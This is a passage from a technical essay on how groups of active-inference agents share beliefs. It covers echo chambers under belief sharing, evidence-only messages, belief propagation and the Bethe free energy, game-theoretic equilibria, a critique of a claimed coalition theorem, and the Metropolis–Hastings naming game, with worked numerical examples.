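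Part of this outcome follows from the learning procedure. Agents are more likely to accept a change to their mapping if it makes words more informative, and they revise their priors in the same direction. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is guaranteed to select precise mappings, though it need not lead three agents to the *same* mapping. The agents probably converge because they hear one another's words while watching the same visitor, so a chance association in one agent's speech becomes evidence for the others.

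In a further test, the novice already understood the others' language but could not interpret what it saw. It learned to do so in about 64 episodes, in effect using the others' words as labels for its training data, and its inferences then matched theirs. A novice that could not hear the others was still unskilled after 512 episodes.

These runs show that the mechanism can work, but they don't compare it with pooling. They are also a poor test of overconfidence, because the first bird was right about the visitor, and exaggerating a correct belief only lowers the free energy.

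### Echo chambers and self-doubt

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a belief of 0.5. Ben sees one falling reading, which raises his belief to 0.73, and no more evidence arrives. They then exchange messages, each taking the other's literally. The correct belief for both is 0.73 throughout the exchange.

| Exchanges | Sharing beliefs | Geometric pooling, equal weights | Sharing only new evidence |
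|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

After one exchange, belief sharing gives exactly the right answer, while pooling is too cautious. In each later round, each agent adds the other's log odds to its own, so both agents' log odds double. In a group of $N$ agents who all hear one another, belief sharing counts an observation made $k$ rounds ago $N^{k-1}$ times, whereas pooling would never count it more than once.

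Exchanging messages inflates priors in the same way. If Ana and Ben both start at 0.6 because they read the same newspaper, three exchanges take them to 0.96 without any observation.

In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem with agents who search for a stationary object on a network of locations. An agent at the object's location sees it with probability 0.8, and an agent elsewhere mistakenly reports seeing it with probability 0.2.

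In one simulation by Çatal and colleagues, two agents start with a slight belief that the object is at location 11 or 13. The researchers restrict the agents' movement so that they can't gather evidence about the object's true location. The agents still grow more confident in those two locations as they exchange beliefs. The researchers call this an echo chamber, and report that agents rarely escape it unless all of them change their minds sufficiently at the same time.

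In the other simulation, four agents move freely but start with a strong belief that the object is at location 1. All of them eventually go there and don't see it, but they still can't rule the location out. The researchers call this self-doubt because the agents discount their own observations in favour of what the others tell them.

Suppose each agent puts the odds on location 1 against another location at 9 to 1. Each failure to see the object there divides the odds by 4, so an agent working alone would favour the other location after two failures. But one exchange among four agents raises the odds to $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. A failed search then reduces them only to about 1,640 to 1, because the exchange has already counted the old belief four times and the new evidence counts only once. The next exchange raises the remaining odds to the fourth power again.

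### Sending only the new evidence

The remedy is to change the message. Instead of its whole belief, each agent sends only the likelihood of its latest observation under each hypothesis. Ana then updates as if she had made Ben's observation herself:

$$q_i^{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto \pi_i(\theta)\prod_j \ell_j(x_j|\theta).$$

She counts her own prior and each observation once, and Ben's prior never reaches her. If everyone starts with the same prior, hears everyone else and makes separate observations, they all reach the centralised posterior. When Çatal and colleagues repeated both simulations with this rule, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared. In the four-agent example, the first failed search would lower everyone's odds from 9 to 2.25.

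They also compared how often either of two agents found the object, running every combination of starting points and object locations five times. Agents who shared evidence did about as well as agents who shared beliefs, and both did better than agents who didn't communicate or who moved at random. So the failures need not hurt average performance in this task. The researchers had produced those failures by giving agents misleading priors, and agents who start out undecided have no prior to amplify.

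Sharing evidence solves the problem by removing the restriction that makes social learning difficult. If agents can report what each observation implies, they have little need to merge beliefs. But sharing evidence has drawbacks that sharing beliefs avoids. In the line of three forecasters, Chloe's readings would never reach Ana, because Ben passes on only his own. Ben could forward Chloe's too, but in a network with several routes, forwarded reports would need labels to show which ones Ana had already counted. A missed message is also lost for good, whereas a belief summarises past evidence for agents who join late. Two agents who read the same barometer would still count its reading twice.

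Çatal and colleagues assume that agents cooperate fully and honestly, and leave dishonesty to future work. A dishonest agent can send false likelihoods as easily as false beliefs.

### Choosing whom to read

So far, we have assumed that everyone hears all their neighbours. But people choose whom to listen to. Active inference can treat this choice like any other action, which an agent scores by its expected free energy.

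*Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) models a social network loosely based on Twitter. At each step, every agent posts a hashtag for one of two incompatible ideas and reads one neighbour's latest post. It then updates its beliefs about which idea is true and what that neighbour thinks. This is more careful than taking a message at face value, because "Ben believes a storm is coming" and "a storm is coming" are separate hypotheses.

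The model's likelihood includes a confirmation bias. Agents think a neighbour's posts match the neighbour's beliefs 73% of the time if those beliefs are wrong, and 80% to 98% of the time if they are right, depending on the strength of the bias. An agent who believes in the first idea therefore expects to learn more from others who believe in it. It reads their posts out of curiosity and has no preference for agreement.

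This likelihood also lets repetition count as evidence. Suppose Ana is sure that Ben believes in the first idea. With the strongest bias, each post he writes in favour of it multiplies her odds on it by 0.98/0.73, or about 1.35. Ten such posts take her from even odds to about 20 to 1, although she already knew what he would say.

For each combination of settings, Albarracin and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 15 agents and 100 steps. They measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest final belief in one of the ideas. A single dissenter can make this gap large, so it doesn't show how evenly the group has split.

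Sparse networks polarised whatever the strength of the bias, because agents had few neighbours to choose from and poorly connected parts of the network settled on different ideas by chance. Agents in denser networks were more likely to agree. A strong bias partly offset this, and with the strongest bias most runs ended in polarisation even when 80% of possible links existed. Overall, density mattered more than the bias. Polarisation also increased when agents formed a habit of rereading the same neighbours.

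Agents with a weak bias polarised more when they thought their neighbours changeable. The researchers had expected this belief to make agents keep checking on everyone, and so reach agreement more often. The agents did keep rereading their neighbours, but mostly those they agreed with. With a strong bias, it made no clear difference how changeable they thought others were.

In these simulations, no idea is actually true or false. Agents treat posts as evidence about the world, but the posts reflect only other agents' beliefs. The model can therefore show when a group divides, but not whether it would still divide if observations of the world regularly contradicted one side.

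Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023), in *Small steps for mankind*, use a similar approach to study how a new idea spreads through a culture. Of their 50 agents, 49 start out supporting the status quo, some more firmly than others. The last holds the opposite view and never gives it up. Agents choose whom to meet, and then each expresses some degree of support for the idea. Afterwards, an agent with belief $q$ updates it to

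$$q^{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto q(\theta)\,e_{\text{self}}(\theta)^{\gamma_{\text{self}}}\,e_{\text{other}}(\theta)^{\gamma_{\text{other}}},$$

where the $e$ terms are the views that the two agents expressed and the exponents say how much weight they carry. This is again a product of beliefs, and the exponents need not sum to anything in particular. Unlike the sentinels, these agents do hear themselves. With $\gamma_{\text{self}} = 0.5$, an agent who holds odds of 3 to 1 and says so moves to about 5 to 1, even if the other agent expresses no view either way.

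Here confirmation bias is a preference for hearing views that match one's own, and it is much stronger in some agents than in others. Agents also get a bonus of 0.1 for meeting someone they haven't visited recently, which works against this preference. Suppose Ana can visit Ben, whom she expects to express 80% support for her view, or a stranger, from whom she expects 50%. Her penalty for each visit is the divergence of the view she expects to hear from the view she prefers to hear.

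| Ana's preferred level of support | Cost of visiting Ben | Cost of visiting the stranger, after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.09 | −0.08 |

With the strong preference she goes back to Ben, and with the weak one she tries the stranger.

Kastel and colleagues found that the population separated into groups, which members maintained by choosing whom to talk to. The form of the groups depended strongly on how much weight agents gave to different sources of information. The researchers built in the preference for agreement, its uneven strength and the stubborn dissenter, but the groups emerged from the agents' meetings. With weaker preferences, agents in the same model favour meeting strangers, so minimising free energy does not by itself divide societies.

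Echo chambers can also form without active inference. In coherent belief and opinion propagation, a different kind of model, agents exchange both their opinions and the beliefs behind them. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) reports that exchanging beliefs as well as opinions creates more echo chambers, and that requiring each agent's beliefs and opinions to be consistent creates still more echo chambers of belief, though smaller ones.

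### Learning from what others do

Favouring people who agree with you can also be useful if your own experience keeps correcting you. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent in a bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent sees what others choose but not what they gain. These others may be experts, beginners or agents with different goals.

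Suppose Ana eats at one of three restaurants every day. From her own meals, she gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the best for her. Choosing each restaurant with exactly these probabilities is a standard method, Thompson sampling. Call this distribution $p_{\text{own}}$, and let $\hat p_j$ be her estimate of how often colleague $j$ goes to each restaurant. For each colleague, she looks for the distribution $p$ over restaurants that minimises

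$$F_j(p) = c\,D(p\|p_{\text{own}}) - \mathbb{E}_p[\log \hat p_j],$$

where $c$ is a constant that says how much her own experience counts. The minimiser is proportional to $p_{\text{own}}\,\hat p_j^{\,1/c}$. She then follows the candidate with the lowest score. She scores herself too, and uses $p_{\text{own}}$ unchanged if she wins. With $c = 0.5$, the scores are as follows.

| Whom Ana might follow | How often they choose each restaurant | Lowest $F_j$ |
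|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chloe | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Herself | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Someone who chooses at random | 1/3 each | 1.10 |

Ana follows Ben, who is decisive and tends to agree with her. If she decides after her next meals that the third restaurant is probably the best, Chloe's score falls below Ben's and Ana switches to Chloe.

The formula has the same form as the variational free energy with a step size of $1/c$. Ana's own distribution takes the place of the prior, and a colleague's habits take the place of the likelihood. But the formula ranks people to imitate and is not a free energy, because $\hat p_j$ is not the probability of an observation under a hypothesis, and the lowest score is not the surprise of any data. The two are closest if Ben also uses Thompson sampling and has the same tastes as Ana, because his choices then reveal his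 belief about which restaurant is best. In that case, Ana's rule multiplies her belief by Ben's, and it counts his more than once if $c$ is below 1.

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that if $c$ is between 0 and 1, the agent ends up with the best policy, either its own or that of an equivalent expert. They tested the method mainly on problems with ten actions, averaging over more than 500 runs of 2,000 trials. When the only other agent acted at random or always chose the worst action, the learner soon relied on itself and did about as well as Thompson sampling alone. When the other agent was still learning, the learner did better than Thompson sampling, even if the other agent was no better than itself. It also found the one useful agent in a group with three others that always chose the worst action and two that acted at random. An earlier method that trusts others more readily did better when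 the other agent was a perfect expert, unless the researchers tuned their own method, but it did poorly when no other agent was worth following.

The researchers built in a preference for decisive agents who agree with the learner, but the learner worked out from its own rewards whom to trust and when to stop. The agents of Albarracin and colleagues have no such check. The learner's protection is still incomplete, because if another agent favours the learner's second-best action, the learner may follow that agent for a while before its own experience is good enough to show the difference between that action and the best one.

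Only one agent in these experiments learns socially. The others never observe it, so its choices can't influence theirs. Mirzaei and colleagues leave groups with several social learners to future work. In such a group, an agent could mistake its own influence on its neighbours for independent agreement.

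## Whether the group as a whole minimises a free energy

Each agent that follows the learning rule lowers its own free energy, but this doesn't mean the group as a whole lowers one. The agents' objectives change every round, and the fixed quantity behind them, the group's total misfit, is not a free energy. Some other systems do have a free energy for the whole group, and belief propagation is the clearest example.

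### Leaving out what the recipient said

Belief propagation, which Pearl popularised, is a method for inferring a set of connected unknowns from scattered evidence. Agents exchange messages, much as in belief sharing, but an agent's message to a neighbour combines its own evidence with what its other neighbours have told it, and leaves out whatever that neighbour told it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, in their usual line, all ask about the same storm, and each sees one falling reading. Ben first sends his reading to both colleagues. In the next round he sends Chloe his reading and Ana's, and sends Ana his and Chloe's. Everyone has now counted each of the three readings once, which gives odds of $(0.8/0.3)^3 \approx 19$, or a probability of 0.95. This is the centralised posterior, and further rounds don't change it.

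The method also works if each agent estimates something different. Let $\theta_i$ be the weather in agent $i$'s own town. Suppose each town has a 50% chance of a storm, and neighbouring towns have the same weather 80% of the time. If only Ana has a falling reading, belief propagation gives storm probabilities of 0.73 in her town, 0.64 in Ben's and 0.58 in Chloe's, all exact.

To find the group's free energy, write $q_{ij}$ for a joint belief about two linked towns, $\psi_{ij}$ for the factor that says how well their weather fits together, and $d_i$ for the number of links that town $i$ has. Each link and each town has a free energy of its own:

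$$F_{ij} = \sum_{\theta_i,\theta_j} q_{ij}\log\frac{q_{ij}}{\psi_{ij}\,\ell_i\,\ell_j}, \qquad F_i = \sum_{\theta_i} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{\ell_i}.$$

Ben's town belongs to two links, so adding up the links would count it twice. The Bethe free energy, named after an approximation that the physicist Hans Bethe developed for magnets in 1935, subtracts the surplus:

$$F_{\text{Bethe}} = \sum_{\text{links}} F_{ij} - \sum_i (d_i - 1)\,F_i.$$

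For the three towns, let $\psi$ on Ana and Ben's link be the prior probability of each combination of their weather. On Ben and Chloe's link, let it be the probability of Chloe's weather given Ben's. The first link then contributes 0.60 and the second contributes −0.66. Subtracting Ben's own term, which is also −0.66, gives a total of 0.60, which is the surprise of Ana's reading.

If the network has no loops (routes that return to their starting point without retracing a link), this total is exactly the free energy of the joint belief about all the towns. According to *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013), it is then also convex and has a single minimum. The many local calculations therefore amount to one minimisation in this case, although the group's free energy is not the sum of its members' free energies.

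A weaker form of the connection holds when there are loops. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, prove that, as long as all beliefs are positive, messages stop changing exactly at the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, where no small permitted change in the beliefs changes it to first order. The theorem does not describe how the agents reach those points. A round of messages can raise the Bethe free energy, and until the messages settle, beliefs about overlapping pairs of towns may contradict each other. According to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), updating a message sets one gradient to zero while everything else stays fixed, which often lowers the free energy but is not gradient descent. Other algorithms minimise the Bethe free energy directly and always converge,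 but they are slower.

### What loops break

If Ana and Chloe also talk to each other, the line becomes a triangle. Leaving out the recipient's own message prevents an echo along a single link, but not one that travels round the loop. If all three are asking about the same storm again and only Ana has a reading, she tells Ben, Ben tells Chloe, and Chloe tells Ana, who treats it as new evidence. The reading also travels round the loop in the opposite direction. Ana's belief goes from 0.73 to 0.95 after three rounds and 0.99 after six, and keeps rising.

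If each agent asks about a different town, the echo weakens at every step because one town's weather only roughly predicts the next town's. With links that favour the same weather by 4 to 1, Ana's belief settles at 0.81 instead of staying at 0.73, as it should.

With more loops, agents can become confident without any evidence. In an example from Yedidia and colleagues, four unknowns are all linked to one another and there is no evidence about any of them. If the links favour agreement by less than 3 to 1, beliefs stay at 0.5, as they should. Above that strength, any slight lean in the starting messages grows. At 4 to 1, every agent ends up 95% sure of a storm or 95% sure of calm, depending on the initial lean. *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (2023) uses belief propagation to model people who naively pass on opinions, and finds that the many loops in social networks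 systematically lead to radicalisation and polarisation. It proposes a corrected version of the algorithm, meant to remove the redundant part of each message.

Loops can even leave the group without a joint belief. Suppose the links in the triangle favour the same weather for Ana and Ben and for Ana and Chloe, but different weather for Ben and Chloe, each by 4 to 1. Yedidia and colleagues show that belief propagation settles on pair beliefs with these same odds, which give an 80% probability that Ben's and Chloe's weather differs. But the other two pair beliefs limit that probability to 20% + 20% = 40%, because Ben's and Chloe's weather can differ only if one of them has different weather from Ana. No joint distribution fits all three pair beliefs, so the minimum of the Bethe free energy is not the free energy of any joint belief the group could hold.

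How much this matters depends on the network. In *Generalized Belief Propagation*, Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss tested a ten-by-ten grid with random links and very weak evidence, designed to expose the method's weaknesses. For one unknown with an exact probability of 0.401, ordinary belief propagation gave 0.004, while their generalised version, in which overlapping groups of four exchange messages, gave 0.403. On most of the grids they tried, ordinary belief propagation never converged. It still works very well on some networks with loops, including those used to decode turbo codes. In *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops*, Weiss identifies a class of networks where it finds the most probable combination even though the individual probabilities are wrong. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (2025) still describes loops as the method's main difficulty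 and the generalised version as one remedy.

### A group treated as one agent

In belief propagation, the agents share one model from the start. The free-energy principle more boldly suggests that a group with its own Markov blanket is itself an agent, with a generative model that nobody designed. Waade and colleagues tested a way to find out what such a model looks like. They built a group that repeatedly chooses among three options. One option gives a particular outcome 80% of the time, and each of the others gives it 20% of the time. One member passes the outcomes to 4, 8, 16 or 100 active-inference agents, which vote, and another member turns the votes into the group's choice. The researchers then treated the group as one active-inference agent and estimated its action precision, which is high for an agent that reliably picks the option it considers best and low for one that chooses almost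 at random.

| Members | How the group chooses | Group's precision |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | In proportion to votes | Same as each member's |
| Different precisions | In proportion to votes | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| Different precisions | Option with most votes | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Conflicting preferences | In proportion to votes | Much lower |

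Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of 100 members picks the best option half the time and each of the two other options a quarter of the time. If the group chooses each option with probability proportional to its votes, it also picks the best option half the time. If it takes the option with the most votes, it picks the best one more than 99% of the time. The voting rule can therefore make a group decisive even when its members are hesitant. In the last row, the members are decisive but want different things, so the group looks like a single indecisive agent.

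The group's precision therefore summarises behaviour that could have several causes. It would help predict the group's choices as long as its membership and voting rule stayed the same, but it doesn't separate noise from disagreement. The experiments also leave out learning, because every member already knows the odds of each outcome. They compare the choices of the group and its members, not their free energies.

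Waade and colleagues call it an "outstanding question" whether the free energy under a group's model equals the sum of the free energies under its members' models. The answer depends on how the group's model relates the members' observations. Suppose Ana and Ben each start at 0.5 and see falling pressure on separate barometers. Each reading has a surprise of 0.60, so their minimum free energies sum to 1.20. If they are in distant places with unrelated weather, the group's minimum is also 1.20. If they share the same weather, the probability of both readings is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.365, and the group's minimum is 1.01. It is lower because one falling reading makes the other more likely, which neither individual model takes into account.

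### Agents with different goals

Adding up free energies is harder when agents act and want different things. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) studies agents who play simple games repeatedly. Each agent keeps a separate belief about how likely each player is to cooperate, and doesn't know what the others want. It converts its own payoffs into preferences by giving each outcome a probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}}$, then favours actions with low expected free energy.

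One of the games is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and get 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1, while the other gets 3. If neither tries for the stag, both get 2. Once each player is sure what the other will do, neither has any information left to gain, so the expected free energy equals the expected cost.

| Who hunts the stag | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Total |
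|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Only Ana | 3.44 | 1.44 | 4.88 |
| Neither | 2.44 | 2.44 | 4.88 |

If neither hunts the stag, Ana and Ben would each raise their own cost by trying it alone. They may predict each other perfectly, so that the variational free energy of their beliefs is zero, and each chooses the best available action, but their total cost is still 4 higher than it could be. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hunting the stag together is also a Nash equilibrium.

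Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found the same gap when they added up the expected free energies of simulated agents. In a three-player version of Chicken, where each player would like to defect while the others cooperate, one player always ended up defecting and two cooperating. The total rose as the players settled into these roles, because two of the three had to accept the worse one. In a three-player Stag Hunt that followed, all 50 runs ended in cooperation when two hunters were enough to catch the stag, and none did when it took all three. Players who started with the easier version learned to trust one another, which made them more likely to cooperate in the harder one. The equilibrium the group reached therefore depended partly on its history, rather than on a search for the lowest total.

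*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes Hyland and colleagues' concept of a free-energy equilibrium, in which every agent minimises its own expected free energy given what the others do. There are usually many such equilibria, and in some of them a few agents control the others in a way that leaves the others worse off.

Individual and group objectives can align when all agents have the same goal. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) analyses decision-makers who act in sequence, share one utility and are each penalised for the information they process. The group's objective is the expected utility minus all these penalties, which is a free energy with its sign reversed. Each agent optimises a local version that omits only the penalties of the agents before it. Its choice can't affect those penalties, so any improvement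 in its own objective improves the group's by the same amount.

In the Stag Hunt, suppose Ana and Ben both cared only about the total in the table. If neither was cooperating at first, Ana could try for the stag without raising the total, and Ben would then lower it by 4 by joining her. A group with a common goal can still get stuck short of the best outcome when only a joint change would help, but no agent in it can improve its own score at the group's expense.

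### A theorem about coalitions

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, claim a much more general link between collective free energy and equilibrium. They make three assumptions:

1. Each agent $i$ minimises its own variational free energy $F_i$, so that $-F_i$ is its payoff.
2. Every coalition $C$, meaning any subset of the agents, has an energy $E(C)$. It is the sum of contributions from individual members, pairs, triples and so on.
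3. Behaviour is partly random. A number $\beta$ measures how rational the agents are, and $P(C)$ is the probability that coalition $C$ forms.

The collective free energy is the expected energy minus a multiple of the entropy:

$$F_{\text{coll}}(P) = \sum_C P(C)\,E(C) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{entropy of } P.$$

Its only minimum is $P^*(C) \propto e^{-\beta E(C)}$, by the same argument that shows the Bayesian posterior minimises $F$. This result is standard and correct. According to the main theorem, $P^*$ gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent acting alone can lower its own free energy by more than some $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) restates the theorem with the same rate.

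The proof does not establish this. Because $P^*$ minimises the collective free energy, an agent that changes only whether it takes part can lower the expected *coalition* energy by at most $(\log 2)/\beta$. Bouchaffra and colleagues assert a bound of the same order for the agent's *own* free energy, but their assumptions do not relate the two. Their formula for $\varepsilon$ also measures how much an agent's free energy could rise after a change of strategy, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires a limit on how much it could fall.

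A small example shows that the gap matters. Ana and Ben can each help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. Let $C$ be the set of people who help, and let its energy be minus the sum of the two payoffs, so each helper lowers the energy by 1. Under $P^*$, each person helps with probability $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$, which is 0.73 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 5$. If Ana stopped helping, she would avoid the loss of 1 and Ben's behaviour would stay the same, so her expected gain equals her probability of helping under $P^*$. This gain approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows, but according to the theorem it should approach 0.

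The theorem holds if every agent's free energy equals the coalition's energy, but then the agents have a common goal and the result is unsurprising. The converse theorem, that every cooperative game has such a representation, also relies on a common goal. Its proof sets the energy of each coalition to minus its value and takes "Nash equilibrium" to mean whatever maximises that value. The converse also can't account for games with several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the collective free energy has one minimum, which at high $\beta$ puts almost all the probability on both players hunting the stag, so the equilibrium where neither does is not represented.

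Bouchaffra and colleagues also derive the prediction that an agent's influence on a group rises and then falls as its senses become more precise. They report that models of neurons, schooling fish and learning machines confirm it, but all three use the same formula for the value of a coalition, with different numbers of agents. The researchers added a penalty for high precision to this formula, and without it influence would keep rising. They tuned the size of the penalty, for the fish explicitly "to produce a peak", and added random noise to create variation between runs. The published formula puts the peak close to the reported value for fish (2.70) and learning machines (2.59), but at about 3.15 for neurons, where the paper reports 0.71. These calculations illustrate the prediction but do not test it, because no observation of fish, neurons or trained machines could have changed the results.

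### Agreeing on signs

Work on how languages arise offers a firmer basis for a group objective. Taniguchi's collective predictive coding hypothesis treats shared symbols as the result of Bayesian inference by a whole group, distributed across its members. The best-known implementation is the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, named after a method for drawing random samples from a distribution. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) uses a two-agent version.

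Suppose Ana and Ben are looking at the same cloud and need a sign for it. Each has a belief $q_i(w)$ about which sign $w$ fits best, and they have a current sign. A round of the game works as follows:

1. The speaker draws a sign at random from its own belief and proposes it.
2. The listener divides its own probability for the proposed sign by its own probability for the current one.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, the listener accepts the proposal. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio, and keeps the current sign if it rejects.
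4. The agents swap roles.

In the long run, they use each sign with a frequency proportional to $q_{\text{Ana}}(w)\,q_{\text{Ben}}(w)$, although neither ever sees the other's belief. The Metropolis–Hastings method would normally require both beliefs to calculate the chance of acceptance:

$$\frac{q_{\text{speaker}}(\text{new})\,q_{\text{listener}}(\text{new})}{q_{\text{speaker}}(\text{old})\,q_{\text{listener}}(\text{old})}\times\frac{q_{\text{speaker}}(\text{old})}{q_{\text{speaker}}(\text{new})} = \frac{q_{\text{listener}}(\text{new})}{q_{\text{listener}}(\text{old})}.$$

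The second fraction corrects for how often the speaker proposes each sign. The speaker proposes signs according to its own belief, so that belief cancels out.

For example, let Ana's probabilities for the signs X and Y be 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the pair should use X 73% of the time. When Ana speaks, she changes Y to X with probability 0.8 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.53, and X to Y with probability 0.2. These rates balance when X is in use 0.53/(0.53 + 0.20) ≈ 73% of the time. The rates differ when Ben speaks, but they also balance at 73%.

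The product is also the minimiser of a free energy for the pair,

$$F_{\text{pair}}(p) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q_{\text{Ana}}(w)\,q_{\text{Ben}}(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that $w$ is the current sign. Unlike the Bethe free energy under belief propagation, this one never rises from one round to the next. If the pair starts with Y and Ana speaks, $F_{\text{pair}}$ begins 1.30 above its minimum. After one round it is 0.09 above, and after another round with Ana speaking it is less than 0.01 above. Individual runs still switch between X and Y forever, so the group's belief exists only in how often the signs occur, and neither member holds it.

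The result depends on the acceptance rule. If listeners accepted every proposal, the sign in use would always be the last speaker's proposal, and X would be in use 80% of the time after Ana spoke and 40% after Ben did. As in multiplicative pooling, the product also double-counts any evidence the two agents share.

Nomura and colleagues apply the naming game to emotions. They start from the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people interpret bodily sensations through concepts their community shares. Each simulated agent has an energy level and a body temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 5, and can cool down, warm up, eat, play or sleep. It has preferences about its bodily state and chooses among 15 symbols, each standing for a mixture of actions. An agent favours symbols that lead to actions with low expected free energy, and the game determines which symbol the pair uses.

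If the listener rejects the speaker's symbol, the speaker also shifts its preferences towards the bodily state it would expect from the listener's symbol and away from the one it would expect from its own. Over time, the agents' preferences and symbol probabilities both converged. The researchers interpret this as the emergence of a "social reality" of emotion.

The simulation shows that bodily regulation and communication can work together, but the design makes agreement likely. The rule for changing preferences moves a rejected speaker's preferences towards its partner's, and both agents use a single shared table to translate symbols into actions. The naming game's guarantee applies only while beliefs stay fixed, but here each change in preferences alters the beliefs about symbols, so the pair samples from a changing distribution. An agent that comes to prefer the state it is already in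 also lowers its expected cost without improving its condition.

### When a group objective explains something

We can always find a quantity that a group minimises. If coalitions form with probabilities $P(C)$, we can define the energy of each coalition as $-\log P(C)/\beta$, and the group then minimises its collective free energy whatever it does. A group objective explains behaviour only if we can write it down before observing the group and if the members' own updates lead to its minimum.

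A group's beliefs can minimise a free energy only if the agents have a common model, because otherwise there is no agreed joint probability from which to calculate it. Agents don't need to know the whole model. In belief propagation, each needs only its own evidence and links, and in the naming game, each needs only its own belief about the signs. But they must mean the same thing by the unknowns or signs they exchange.

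Sharing a model isn't enough for agents to reach its posterior if their messages lose track of where evidence came from. The agents in a triangle fail for this reason, although they have the same model as those in a line. The messages agents need depend on the network and the target. In a line, it is enough to leave out the recipient's evidence, but larger networks with loops need richer messages or a more careful method.

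A common goal matters only once agents act. Forecasters who only want to know whether a storm is coming can share an objective even if they want different weather. Hunters must act, and even with accurate beliefs they can settle for less than they could have had. When agents' goals differ, the sum of their expected free energies helps compare outcomes but doesn't predict which one the group will reach.

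The learning rule only partly meets these conditions. Its agents share a list of hypotheses and don't act, but their pooled beliefs don't record which agent contributed what.
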